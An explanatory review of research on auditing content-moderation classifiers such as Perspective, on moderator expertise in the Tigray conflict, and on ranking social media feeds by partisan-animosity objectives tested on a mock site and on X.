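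The missed cases may also have come from the objective itself. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity centres on rudeness and disrespect, so raters who follow it could reasonably disagree about whether it covers a calmly worded racist claim. A user who has read many such comments can tell the developer that the definition needs to cover something else. The developer would not learn this from better training, which would make the classifier reproduce the raters' judgments more faithfully.

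Lam and colleagues call some of the participants' findings "previously underreported". This is more accurate than Stanford HAI's description of them as issues that nobody had flagged before, because a 2021 set of tests called HateCheck had already shown that Perspective had trouble with reclaimed slurs. HateCheck did not test veiled hate, so the participants' findings about it added more to what experts had reported.

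The study shows that 17 non-specialists could find real faults in a classifier in half an hour, including some that experts had neglected. It doesn't show that users find most of a classifier's faults, because researchers would need a list of the faults to work out what share the participants caught, and nobody counted the ones they missed. The result is still useful to developers, since half an hour of 17 people's time costs very little compared with a formal audit.

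### A technical audit found the same faults

Three years later, in *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective and four other commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google's cloud division and Amazon. They used about five million queries from four collections of text. All five services missed too much veiled hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people, and flagged too many reclaimed slurs. They often treated a group's name alone, such as "black", as a sign of hate.

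The match with the 17 participants' reports is good evidence that they had found real patterns. Without that match, one could suspect that they had simply disagreed with Perspective, or that IndieLabel had estimated their opinions wrongly.

Hartmann and colleagues also found patterns that no participant could have seen. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others, and the services flagged too much content related to Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also often flagged both hate and counter-speech, meaning replies that challenge hate. Someone who quotes a racist claim to refute it uses many of the same words as the racist.

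However, the technical audit tested for reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and veiled hate because earlier researchers had described these as problems. A computer can run five million queries, but someone first has to decide what to test. Non-specialists are most useful for that decision, while engineers are better placed to measure how often a fault occurs and which groups it affects.

Language models have had the same trouble. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) tested them on texts by gender-queer people that contained slurs. No model had an F1 score above 0.24 on texts whose authors seemed to belong to the group the slur targets. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a model flags harmless texts or misses harmful ones. For example, a model that caught 60% of the harmful texts would score 0.24 if 85% of its flags were wrong.

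Models have improved since then, but *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that automated moderation still fails to capture communities' attitudes to reclaimed language. Those attitudes also vary within a community. Lam and colleagues' participants similarly disagreed about whether a slur for people with intellectual disabilities was acceptable when it wasn't used as an insult.

### Faults that surface in everyday use

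Users also find faults without a tool or an invitation. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) is named after this process, in which users detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour while using it normally. The paper's best-known case began in 2020, after Zoom failed to recognise a Black man's face and erased him from a video call. His colleague, a researcher named Madland, posted a picture of the two of them on Twitter, and the software that automatically cropped pictures in the feed showed only Madland.

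Madland posted about this too, and other users began testing the software with their own pictures. They built on one another's results and posted evidence for and against a pattern, much as researchers would. Twitter said it had checked the software for bias before using it, but according to Shen and colleagues, its tests did not account for how people would use the system.

Shen and colleagues divide these audits into four steps. Someone notices a fault, tells others, tests possible explanations with them and, ideally, gets the fault fixed. An audit can stop at any step. For example, a group of TikTok users came to believe that the app's main feed suppressed posts by people of certain identities, including LGBTQ+ people and people of colour. They worked together to promote those posts, but they could not change how the app ranked posts.

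Developers may miss a fault because they lack the cultural background to recognise the harm, because people use the system in a way nobody planned for, or because norms change after it goes live. One product team spent many months removing bias, mainly around gender and race, from image-captioning software, and then learned from users that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

Everyday audits can also mislead. Users suspected that Twitter's image-cropping software was biased against women after it cut off both women's heads in a picture of two women and two men. But *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, describes the software as tending to focus on white faces and on women. One striking picture can show that a system sometimes fails badly, but users need to check many to find out whom the failures usually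 disadvantage.

*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes that user-driven audits have led large companies to change or stop using algorithms, and lawmakers to propose new policies. In 2021 Twitter offered prizes to people who found harmful biases in its cropping software, and some of the successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning.

### What people find depends on who looks

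DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), in *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, studied how users find faults. They watched each of 23 people search Google Images for signs of bias, and then asked them to keep a 14-day diary of harmful behaviour in any system they used. Afterwards, participants met in groups to discuss some of the cases.

The diaries produced 160 reports with evidence, on subjects including race, gender, age, body type, disability, religion and politics. The researchers paid each participant $5 per report for up to six reports, or at most 138 reports in total. At least 22 reports therefore went unpaid, which suggests that money was not the only motive. Still, people asked and paid to find harm may have been quicker to see it.

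Participants looked for problems they knew from their own lives. Someone who has faced prejudice because of her weight will think to check how an image search treats body types, while other people may never consider it. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found a related pattern in a survey of 17,280 people. Those who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random online comment toxic, as were young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+. The sample is large enough to establish that experience and judgement are related, but the survey can't determine whose judgement a classifier should follow.

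Relying on users' experience also leaves gaps. Nobody who volunteered for DeVos and colleagues' study described themselves as "very conservative", and only half as many men as women took part, although the researchers invited every man who applied. The researchers suggest that the subject mattered more to people from marginalised groups. A platform that relied on similar volunteers might fix many faults but overlook those that mostly affect religious conservatives. *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* (2024) adds that users often rely on second-hand knowledge and bring their own cognitive biases.

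Recruiting more widely may not be enough, because a general pool of people may also lack the right experience. A teacher in Honolulu, for example, may notice an error about Hawaiian history that thousands of paid raters on the mainland would miss. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which describes work with teachers in Hawai'i, says that companies tend to hire user auditors through crowdworking sites, which may not produce the best results. It also says that researchers have paid less attention to tools for particular communities and the harms they face.

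### What developers can do with users' reports

Faults that users notice get fixed only if someone who can change the system acts on them. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes how people who build AI products struggle to recruit suitable users as auditors and to guide them, and often can't tell from the users' reports what to change.

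A complaint that a filter "hates trans people" may be fair, but a developer can't tell from it whether the filter misses attacks on trans people, removes their jokes, or does both. A more useful report would list 40 comments containing one word, identify the 35 that the filter should have allowed, and explain how the speakers were using the word. The developer could then check whether the fault occurs elsewhere and test a correction against the examples.

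IndieLabel and WeAudit both try to connect users with developers. IndieLabel's reports contain examples and reasons. Researchers introduced WeAudit in 2025 and designed its audit steps with both users and industry practitioners, so that practitioners could act on what users found. Involving practitioners makes sense because users can't be expected to know what evidence a developer needs. A clear report lets developers correct a problem, but they don't have to act on it.

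Lam would like platforms to run end-user audits before they deploy a system, when changes are easier and nobody has been harmed. If a platform refuses, someone else can host the audit, provided they can get suitable data. Lam told Stanford HAI that users must then rely on public pressure. Lam and colleagues later opened IndieLabel to the public and arranged for its reports to go into a database of AI faults. Users can now publish what they find without the developer's permission, though the developer still decides whether to respond.

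According to Stanford HAI, Lam thinks the same approach would work for feed ranking if the tool were rebuilt around the platform's model. A participant might rate 20 posts by how much they deserve a place near the top, and the tool would show where the platform's ranking differs. Auditing a feed would be harder than auditing toxicity, because a toxicity score depends only on the text, while a post's place in a feed depends on the user's history and the other posts available that day.

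### Moderation workers see how the rules fail

People who work in moderation see thousands of decisions and know how a company produces them. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran design workshops with 33 of them, from part-time moderators to corporate vice presidents, at technology companies and in civil society. They agreed that good moderation is principled, consistent, contextual, proactive, transparent and accountable, and that companies fail to achieve this.

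The workshops traced the failure mostly to how companies organise the work. Firms spend too little on safety because it conflicts with business goals. They hire low-paid contractors to judge hundreds of items a day, often in seconds, under complex rules that change frequently. They also want one set of rules for the whole world, so their policies end up vague and assume a Western setting. A developer who sees only a classifier's error rate could easily mistake these problems for technical ones and train a larger model on the same hurried ratings.

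The list of six qualities is less helpful to someone writing an objective, because almost everyone would accept it and two of its items can conflict. Moderation that is consistent treats the same words the same way, even when their context, such as who wrote them and where, may call for different treatment. The workshop participants also had reason to be critical of their industry, so the workshops are better evidence of how moderation fails than of how often it fails.

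### Experts on a war found meanings the rules left out

The war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, killed hundreds of thousands of people between 2020 and 2022, and calls for ethnic violence spread widely on social media. In *The Role of Expertise in Effectively Moderating Harmful Social Media Content*, presented at the CHI conference in 2025, researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and several universities show in detail what moderators need to know to recognise such posts.

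The seven experts included journalists, activists and a former moderator, and between them they read Amharic, Tigrinya, Arabic and English. Over four months they rated 340 Twitter posts from a collection of 5.5 million. They used a codebook, a set of written instructions meant to let different people rate the same text in the same way. The researchers based it on X's rules about hateful and violent speech.

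Moderators needed more than fluency in a language to judge posts written in it. *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* (Ali, 2026), an account by one of the researchers, gives the example of "Woyane", which means "revolutionary" in Tigrinya. Elsewhere in Ethiopia and in Eritrea, people may use it for the Tigray People's Liberation Front, a political party, or for Tigrayans as a whole. A platform's rules may protect an ethnic group from attacks that they permit against a party, so moderators need to know which meaning is intended. A moderator who knows only the dictionary meaning would miss attacks on Tigrayans, while a ban on the word would silence Tigrayans who use it with pride.

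*What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, among the experts, journalists were better at recognising misinformation and activists at spotting slurs against particular communities. Some experts pointed out that people had invented new dehumanising words that weren't in the codebook, so a developer could have applied X's rules perfectly and still missed posts containing them.

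The experts disagreed about 71% of the posts at first and 40% after five rounds of discussion. Of the labels that would have won a simple vote, 51% differed from the ones the group reached through discussion. This may be partly because one expert sometimes knew something the others didn't. In a vote, the only expert who recognises a slur loses to six who don't, but in a discussion that expert can explain it and may change the others' minds.

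Discussion can also favour whoever argues best, so the agreed labels may be wrong, and there was no independent answer to check them against. The experts were few, they studied one war, and some of them had presumably taken a side in it. These are reasons to be careful with the percentages, but they matter less for findings like the one about "Woyane", which anyone who knows the region can verify.

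The researchers then interviewed 15 moderators who had worked for a large platform through a contractor. The contractor had hired them for their languages and tested their cultural knowledge with questions about public figures and events, but anyone could have looked up the answers. Because of staff shortages, the moderators sometimes judged posts in dialects they didn't know. The contractor settled disagreements by vote, so the larger ethnic group tended to win whether or not it was right.

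Many of the moderators had told their superiors that the rules were faulty, with little result. Iyer reports that platform representatives usually had the last word. So moderators already know some of what developers miss, but the company has no good way to get that knowledge into the rules. All the interviewees worked through one contractor, but Blackwell, whose workshops covered a much wider range of employers, also describes workers who lack the power to fix the problems they see.

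### Missing knowledge in other languages

Facebook's moderation of Arabic posts suggests that such problems also occur outside wars. Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen (2025) showed Arab raters 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted. They found that the raters' understanding of Facebook's published rules clearly differed from how the company had applied them. Because ten people rated each post, this finding depends less on individual taste than most of the evidence here. But the sample included only deleted posts, so the study can't show what Facebook wrongly left up.

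Developers can also pass such gaps on from one classifier to the next. Researchers interviewed for *Think Outside the Data* (2025) worked on languages with little data and had little money for human raters. To save effort, they often ran existing toxicity tools over a large collection of posts and sent raters only those the tools flagged as negative. They also said that these tools miss cultural nuances. If a tool doesn't recognise a local insult, posts containing it may never reach the raters, and the new classifier won't learn it. Native speakers on the rating team can't correct this unless they also help choose which posts to rate.

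### A complaint is not yet an objective

A person who notices a fault may not know what rule would remove it. Participants in Lam and colleagues' study said that Perspective scored veiled attacks too low and friendly uses of reclaimed slurs too high. Suppose it gives a veiled attack a score of 0.3 and a friendly use of a reclaimed slur a score of 0.8. A forum that removes everything above 0.25 catches the attack but also deletes the friendly comment. Raising the threshold to 0.85 keeps both comments. No threshold removes only the attack, because the friendly comment has the higher score, so the forum needs a different definition of what to remove.

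Writing that definition brings new problems. A rule that always allows the slur protects people who use it as an insult. Allowing only members of the group to use it would require the system to identify them, which many may not want, and strangers could pretend to belong. To catch veiled hate, a moderator might tell the system to flag any statement that one group is worth less than another. That would also flag people who quote such a statement to argue against it, and commercial services already flag too much counter-speech.

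The participants' reports are useful as test cases, since any proposed rule should handle the comments they selected. But someone still has to say what distinguishes the acceptable comments from the others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026) describes how peacebuilders, including a group from Sudan, began to do this while rating posts for a classifier of conflict-related content. Raters from different professions sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the same post, and they could resolve the disagreement only by explaining their reasons. The work produced reasons that other people could examine, dispute and apply to later posts, although it did not give the raters the technical knowledge that the organisers had expected.

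## How does a social scientist's concept become a ranking objective?

A complaint such as "this feed makes people hate the other party" contains no rule that a computer could apply. Social scientists face much the same problem when they study hatred or trust. They have to define the concept precisely enough that different researchers can measure it and get comparable results. Once they can define and measure a concept, they call it a construct. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proposes building ranking objectives from existing constructs.

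Researchers start with an established construct, write a codebook for recognising it in posts, and rate a sample of posts by hand. They then turn the codebook into prompts, or written instructions, so that a language model can rate any number of posts, and they rank the feed by those ratings. They call the result a societal objective function. Their test case was partisan animosity, meaning negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards supporters of the opposing party.

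### Eight attitudes from a survey

The construct came from *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, Science, 2024), which Jia and colleagues knew from an earlier version. The megastudy tested 25 short online treatments on 32,059 American Democrats and Republicans. One treatment was a video of people who disagree about politics getting on well. The researchers measured the treatments' effects on eight attitudes, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

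| Attitude | Meaning | Survey question, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters | How warm or cold do you feel towards them? |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for the party's gain | Should your party refuse to accept elections it loses? |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against the other party's supporters | Is violence justified if the other party wins more races? |
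| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to elect your own party's candidates even if they violate democratic principles | Would you vote for a candidate who said the party should not accept defeat? |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party | Would you like the two parties' representatives to work together? |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can you trust most people, or do you need to be very careful? |
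| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other party's supporters | How comfortable are you having close friends among them? |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Scepticism about facts that favour the other party's view | Did the other party's president lawfully win the election? |

In their table, Jia and colleagues pair the questions about cooperation, trust and friendship with the wrong attitudes. The correct pairings are in Voelkel and colleagues' table.

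The question about warmth is a feeling thermometer, on which 0 is very cold and 100 is very warm. Researchers subtract the answer from 100 to get animosity, so someone who gives the other party 30 degrees of warmth has an animosity of 70. Among people in the megastudy who received no treatment, animosity averaged 68, while support for partisan violence averaged only 11.

### From measuring people to measuring posts

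These questions are meant for people to answer, so Jia and colleagues had to decide what it means for a post to score high on, say, social distance. It could mean that the author avoids the other party's supporters, or that readers will want to avoid them after seeing the post. They chose the second meaning, so a rating estimates how much a post would promote the attitude in its readers.

That choice suits a ranking objective, which is supposed to change how a feed affects its readers. But most of the testing that made the construct attractive no longer applies. Political scientists have good reason to think that a question about close friends measures social distance in the person who answers it, but they have no comparable evidence that a particular kind of post makes readers want fewer friends from the other party. To get that evidence, researchers would have to show people posts with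 high and low ratings and then ask them the survey questions.

Raters can't see a post's effect on its readers, so they use a codebook to look for features of the text. Two members of the team adapted the published definitions and added features as they worked, such as "emotion or exaggeration". For partisan animosity, the two features are partisan name-calling and emotion or exaggeration. A post gets a 1 if it has neither, a 2 if it has one, and a 3 if it has both.

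Some of the attitudes changed a good deal between the survey and the codebook. In the survey, biased evaluation of facts means doubting something true because it helps the other party, but under the codebook a post can get a higher rating for it just by discussing a controversial issue from a political stance, which a great many political posts do. The survey has quite different questions for opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust, but the codebook lists the same two features and the same scoring rule for both, so a rater who follows it literally will always give a post the same rating on each.

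The two researchers used the codebook to rate 405 public posts from political Facebook pages, all from January 2023. The posts each had between 24 and 92,520 likes, shares, comments and other reactions. The researchers gave each post eight ratings from 1 to 3 and added them up for a total between 8 and 24.

The two raters agreed closely. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.895 for the total. For single attitudes, it ranged from 0.70 for partisan violence to 0.89 for partisan animosity. This is good evidence that they applied the codebook in the same way, but they had also written it. A harder test would be to give it to strangers, ideally from both parties. Even then, agreement would show only that the instructions are clear, because raters can agree while measuring the wrong thing.

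### What the total rewards

The written rules are public, so anyone can apply them to a post. The table does this for two invented posts. Post A reads, "The other party is a pack of clowns, the worst people ever to hold office." Post B reads, "Our governors should decline to follow rulings by judges the other party appointed."

| Attitude | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 3 | 1 |
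| Support for undemocratic practices | 2 | 1–3 |
| Support for partisan violence | 2 | 1 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 1–3 | 1 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 3 | 1 |
| Social distrust | 3 | 1 |
| Social distance | 1–3 | 1 |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **17–21** | **9–11** |

The ranges mark cases the rules don't cover. For undemocratic practices, post A gets a 2 for its tone alone. The rule has no rating for post B, which calmly supports such a practice. The rule for partisan violence likewise has no rating for a calm call for violence.

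Even if post B gets the highest possible rating there, its total is far below post A's. A feed that demotes posts with high totals would therefore rank a crude insult below a proposal to defy the courts. A father's furious post about the closing of his son's clinic would get at least 14, even with no insult in it, and would also rank below post B. Jia and colleagues warn that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice. This is a practical problem under their rules, which list emotion or exaggeration as a feature for all eight attitudes.

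The eight attitudes don't really count equally. The researchers gave each rating the same weight in the total, without testing alternatives, but name-calling can raise six of the eight ratings and emotion can raise all of them, so the total depends heavily on tone. A calm refusal to work with the other party isn't even among the features listed for opposition to bipartisanship.

The megastudy gives another reason to doubt a single total, because some of the eight attitudes, which Voelkel and colleagues reported one by one, move separately. Treatments that lowered partisan animosity also tended to lower social distrust (the two effects had a correlation of 0.73). But the effects on partisan animosity had a correlation of only 0.25 with those on support for undemocratic practices, and −0.02 with those on support for violence. A video about countries where democracy had collapsed lowered support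 for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points and raised support for violence by 2.3, so the sum of the two alone would have shown an improvement.

Voelkel and colleagues also use "antidemocratic" more narrowly, to mean support for violence and for breaking democratic principles. They explicitly exclude opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of facts, whereas Jia and colleagues apply the label to all eight. A person who dislikes compromise with the other party could fairly object to an algorithm that classes this view with support for political violence.

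None of this invalidates the method. Jia and colleagues say they expect others to refine the codebook and that their approach doesn't depend on its exact wording. Some of the team soon changed it themselves for an experiment on X, reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024). They dropped the name-calling and exaggeration features, asked a model a yes-or-no question about each attitude, and flagged political posts that showed at least four of the eight attitudes.

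### Can a language model apply the codebook?

Two people can rate 405 posts, but a platform would need ratings for millions, so Jia and colleagues used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wrote one prompt for each attitude, with its name, its definition, the features to look for and the rule for turning those features into a rating. The model received a post with each prompt and returned a rating and a reason. The prompts contained no rated examples, so the written instructions were the model's only guidance on how to rate.

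The researchers used 205 of the posts to improve the prompts and the other 200 to test them. On those 200, the model's totals had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human totals and differed from them by 1.2 points on average. Krippendorff's alpha between the model and the humans was 0.78, lower than the 0.895 between the two humans but still high.

The results for single attitudes were much more uneven. Alpha was 0.81 for partisan animosity, 0.73 for partisan violence and 0.51 for biased evaluation of facts. The model did worst on two of the attitudes that most clearly threaten democracy, with an alpha of 0.32 for undemocratic candidates and −0.09, slightly worse than chance, for undemocratic practices.

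Jia and colleagues explain that the sample contained almost no examples of these two attitudes, and add that the errors hardly affected the overall order for the same reason. Human raters gave 99% of the test posts a 1 on each, which left about two posts per attitude for the model to find. The errors mattered little in this sample, but a platform might care most about the rare post that calls for ignoring an election result, and the study provides almost no evidence that the model would catch it.

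A second cause may be that the model applied the prompt more literally than the human raters did. The prompt says that any post with name-calling or emotion should get at least a 2 for undemocratic practices. Ratings for partisan animosity, which depend only on those same two features, varied much more than 99% to 1%, so the raters can't have followed the rule for undemocratic practices strictly. They probably used common sense and gave a 1 to heated posts that had nothing to do with elections or courts. If the model followed the rule literally, it would often have disagreed with them, and its rating differed from theirs on more than a quarter of the posts.

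Raters who wrote a codebook know what they meant by it and may not notice that they are correcting it as they go, which is a common hazard when people hand their instructions to a machine. Today's models follow instructions far better than GPT-4 did, so it is more important that people write instructions that match what they mean. It would help if the experts reviewed every post on which they and the model disagree and asked whether the model or the rule was wrong.

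### Did the feeds change how people felt?

Jia and colleagues tested feeds built from the human ratings before automating anything, and they recommend that companies do the same. This order was sensible because if feeds based on the experts' own ratings had no effect, there would have been no point in teaching a model to copy those ratings.

In March 2023 they randomly assigned 1,380 American partisans to seven groups. Six groups read 60 political posts on a mock platform called PolitiFeed, in about seven minutes on average, and the seventh saw no feed. One feed put posts with high totals at the bottom. Another replaced them with posts that supported democratic attitudes, and a third blurred them behind a content warning that readers could click through. The other three ranked posts by engagement, by date, or to balance liberal and conservative sources. Afterwards, participants rated their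 warmth towards the other party.

The table shows how each group's animosity differed from that of the people who read the engagement feed. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two feeds had the same effect.

| Feed | Difference in animosity | p-value | Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | Seconds on the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked by engagement | – | – | 4.53 | 400 |
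| High totals moved down | −4.97 | 0.02 | 4.80 | 489 |
| High totals replaced | −4.48 | 0.04 | 5.20 | 337 |
| Content warnings | −3.21 | 0.10 | 4.47 | 441 |
| Chronological | −4.82 | 0.02 | 4.71 | 445 |
| Ideologically balanced | −0.95 | 0.65 | 4.76 | 376 |
| No feed | −8.07 | below 0.001 | – | – |

People who read the feed that moved down posts with high totals were about five degrees warmer towards the other party than people who read the engagement feed, a difference of 0.25 SD. The treatments in the megastudy lowered animosity by 5.0 points on average, which Voelkel and colleagues equate with about eight years of its recent rise. But only about a third of the megastudy's effect remained after two weeks, and Jia and colleagues measured their effect immediately after people finished reading.

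The evidence from this first experiment is weaker than it looks from the p-values. Seven groups allow 21 pairwise comparisons, and about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if none of the groups really differed. Jia and colleagues planned to correct for this, but the p-values they print match uncorrected ones. Only the group that saw no feed differs enough from the engagement-feed group for the result to remain significant after correcting for all 21 comparisons.

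The replication is more convincing. In June 2023, 558 new participants read either the engagement feed, a feed based on the human ratings or a feed based on GPT-4's ratings. Animosity averaged 74.8 after the engagement feed, 69.0 after the human-rated feed and 69.3 after the GPT-4-rated feed. Both reductions remained significant after correction. For this purpose, at least, GPT-4's ratings worked about as well as the experts', despite its trouble with single attitudes.

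But the chronological feed in the first experiment did just as well, and it needed no construct, codebook or language model. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that ranking by engagement may be the main danger. They suggest that their objective would appeal to platforms that want to keep choosing what people see. This is reasonable, since people spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram when their feeds were chronological. Still, the experiment shows only that the new objective beat ranking by engagement, not that it beat having no ranking objective. The replication didn't include a chronological feed.

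The comparison with engagement also makes the new objective look better than it should. PolitiFeed's engagement feed sorted posts by their total reactions from everyone on Facebook and counted a like the same as a share, whereas a real platform predicts what each user will do. Every post on PolitiFeed was also political, while Jia and colleagues cite estimates that political posts make up about 2% of what people see on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. They give this difference as one reason why they found an effect when a large experiment with Meta had found none from switching people to a chronological feed.

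The people who saw no feed had the lowest animosity. They differed by about three degrees from readers of the feed that moved posts with high totals down, a gap that could easily be chance. That feed probably did less damage than the engagement feed, rather than making people fonder of the other party.

Besides animosity, Jia and colleagues measured only one of the eight attitudes, support for undemocratic practices, and none of the feeds changed it. This fits the megastudy's finding that it moves separately from animosity. So although the objective is named after eight attitudes, it has been shown to affect only animosity. In both experiments, that effect came mainly from people with weak ties to their party, though the researchers had not planned that analysis.

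### Engagement and free speech

In the Stanford HAI article *Building a Social Media Algorithm That Actually Promotes Societal Values* (2024), Jia says the result should be "exciting news for industry" because it suggests that ranking by societal values won't reduce engagement. The experiments are only weak evidence for this. Participants spent similar amounts of time on the feeds, but they had been recruited for a study and asked to read 60 posts, and they weren't deciding whether to open the app again the next day. Reading times also varied so widely that even the replication could have missed a 10% drop, and platforms act on much smaller changes.

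The satisfaction ratings are more encouraging. Readers liked the feed with replaced posts better than the engagement feed, regardless of party. Democrats also preferred the feed that moved posts with high totals down, while Republicans liked it about as much as the engagement feed.

Content warnings did worst of the three designs. Participants who saw them felt more strongly that the platform was threatening free speech or manipulating its users than participants who saw any other feed, by 0.57 to 0.77 SD. Democrats who saw the warnings had lower animosity than those who read the engagement feed (75 against 82), while Republicans had slightly higher animosity (75 against 72). Jia and colleagues describe this as a backfire among conservatives. The difference between the parties was not statistically reliable, though, so the Republican result may be due to chance.

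Moving or replacing posts raised no such concern about free speech. The researchers count this in favour of those designs, but participants may not have objected because they didn't notice the change. Readers can see that someone has intervened when a post is blurred, whereas a reordered feed looks like any other feed. The same participants might have reacted quite differently if they had been told that the platform was demoting posts for the political attitudes they expressed, and a platform that published its objective would have to tell its users this.

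### Who wrote this objective?

The finished objective is written in plain English, like the policies that some moderation models apply, so a political scientist who disagrees with how two posts are ranked can see which rule is responsible and rewrite it. Jia and colleagues similarly say that the approach could let a wider range of researchers test new algorithms.

However, they did not test whether such a person could do the job. Voelkel and colleagues, who include political scientists, psychologists and sociologists, supplied the definitions and the survey questions. Jia and Lam's team chose what to look for in a post, wrote the rules and the prompts, and decided to add up the ratings. The team's advisers were a computer scientist and a professor of communication, which is a social science, so engineers weren't working alone. But the people who knew the construct best had designed it for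 surveys, and others made nearly all the decisions that turned it into an objective.

Most of the problems also arose in those decisions. A specialist in social trust would probably have noticed that two different attitudes had ended up with the same rule, and someone who studies democratic decline would be unlikely to have left calm support for defying the courts without a rating. But the same specialist might not have thought to hold back 200 posts for a fair test of the prompts. The study is good evidence that a social scientist's concept can become a working objective, but only partial evidence that social scientists can write one by themselves. Testing that would require giving them the prompts and letting them try.

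## What happened when researchers' objectives were tested on live feeds?

An objective that works during seven minutes on a mock site like PolitiFeed may have no effect, or only a temporary one, on a real platform, where the posts already suit the user's tastes and people come back every day. To test this, researchers have to change what people see on the platforms they already use, and for a long time that usually required the platform's permission.

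### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, Meta let academics work with the company on a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. Some users got a chronological feed. Others saw fewer reshared posts, fewer posts from sources that shared their politics, or no political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

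Piccardi and colleagues suggest that such changes are too broad. A chronological feed stops promoting both hostile and thoughtful posts, and a feed with fewer posts from a user's own side can still be full of insults. To test whether hostile posts make people dislike the other party, an experiment has to change how many of those posts they see.

Gauthier and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on their 2023 experiment on X, which randomly assigned people to the chronological or the algorithmic feed. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand and the rest the algorithmic one, so the experiment tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

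Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They also became 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Users who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one didn't change their views on either subject.

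The likely reason is that people keep following the accounts they discover. Those who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts also appear in a chronological feed. By the end, these people's chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced whom its users followed in the same way, turning it off in 2020 would have been too late to show any effect. However, people who had picked the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

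Neither switch changed affective polarisation, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one. A researcher who measured only that gap would have concluded that X's algorithm had no political effect.

### How to re-rank a feed without the platform

When someone opens X in a desktop browser, the page loads a ranked batch of posts from X's servers. A browser extension, a small program that the user adds to the browser, can intercept the batch before the page displays it. The extension sends the posts to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them. The page then shows the new list as if it had come from X. Researchers need the user's consent to do this, but not X's.

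The detour takes time, and people may leave a slow page. Both teams that used this method therefore also slowed the control group's feeds. Stray and colleagues sent every feed through the same server, which always waited half a second before replying. They added the delay gradually over each person's first two weeks, so that fewer people would notice it and uninstall the extension.

A browser extension can't re-rank feeds in the phone apps where people do most of their scrolling. It also works only on the posts the platform has sent, which came in batches of about 50 on X in Stray and colleagues' experiment. If all 50 are angry, re-ranking can only put the least angry first. Researchers who want to add better posts need their own source of them.

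### More and fewer hostile posts on X

In a 2025 *Science* paper, Piccardi and colleagues used an extension to test a version of the hostility score that Jia and colleagues had tried on PolitiFeed. In the summer of 2024, they recruited US users of X whose For You feed was at least 5% political. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days, then re-ranked it for seven. In all, 1,256 people finished.

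The researchers ran two experiments side by side, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile political posts far down the feed, so people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, so people saw 23% more.

The day after the experiments, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder than their control group (0.17 to 4.79). Both estimates are uncertain, but the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted, which is much more convincing than either result alone. The effects didn't differ detectably between Republicans and Democrats.

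The extension also placed short questions in the feed. On a scale from 0 to 100, people shown fewer hostile posts reported 5.1 points less anger and 3.7 points less sadness, while those shown more reported 5.1 points more anger and 4.4 points more sadness. Calm and excitement didn't change. The differences had disappeared by the final survey, so the effects probably last only about as long as people are scrolling.

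About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, and the others guessed at changes the researchers hadn't made. This makes it less likely that people worked out the purpose of the study and gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

In an unplanned analysis, three of the eight attitudes in the score predicted colder feelings: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and biased evaluation of facts. Support for violence and support for undemocratic practices did not. As on PolitiFeed, the objective seems to work more by reducing everyday hostility than by hiding threats to democracy.

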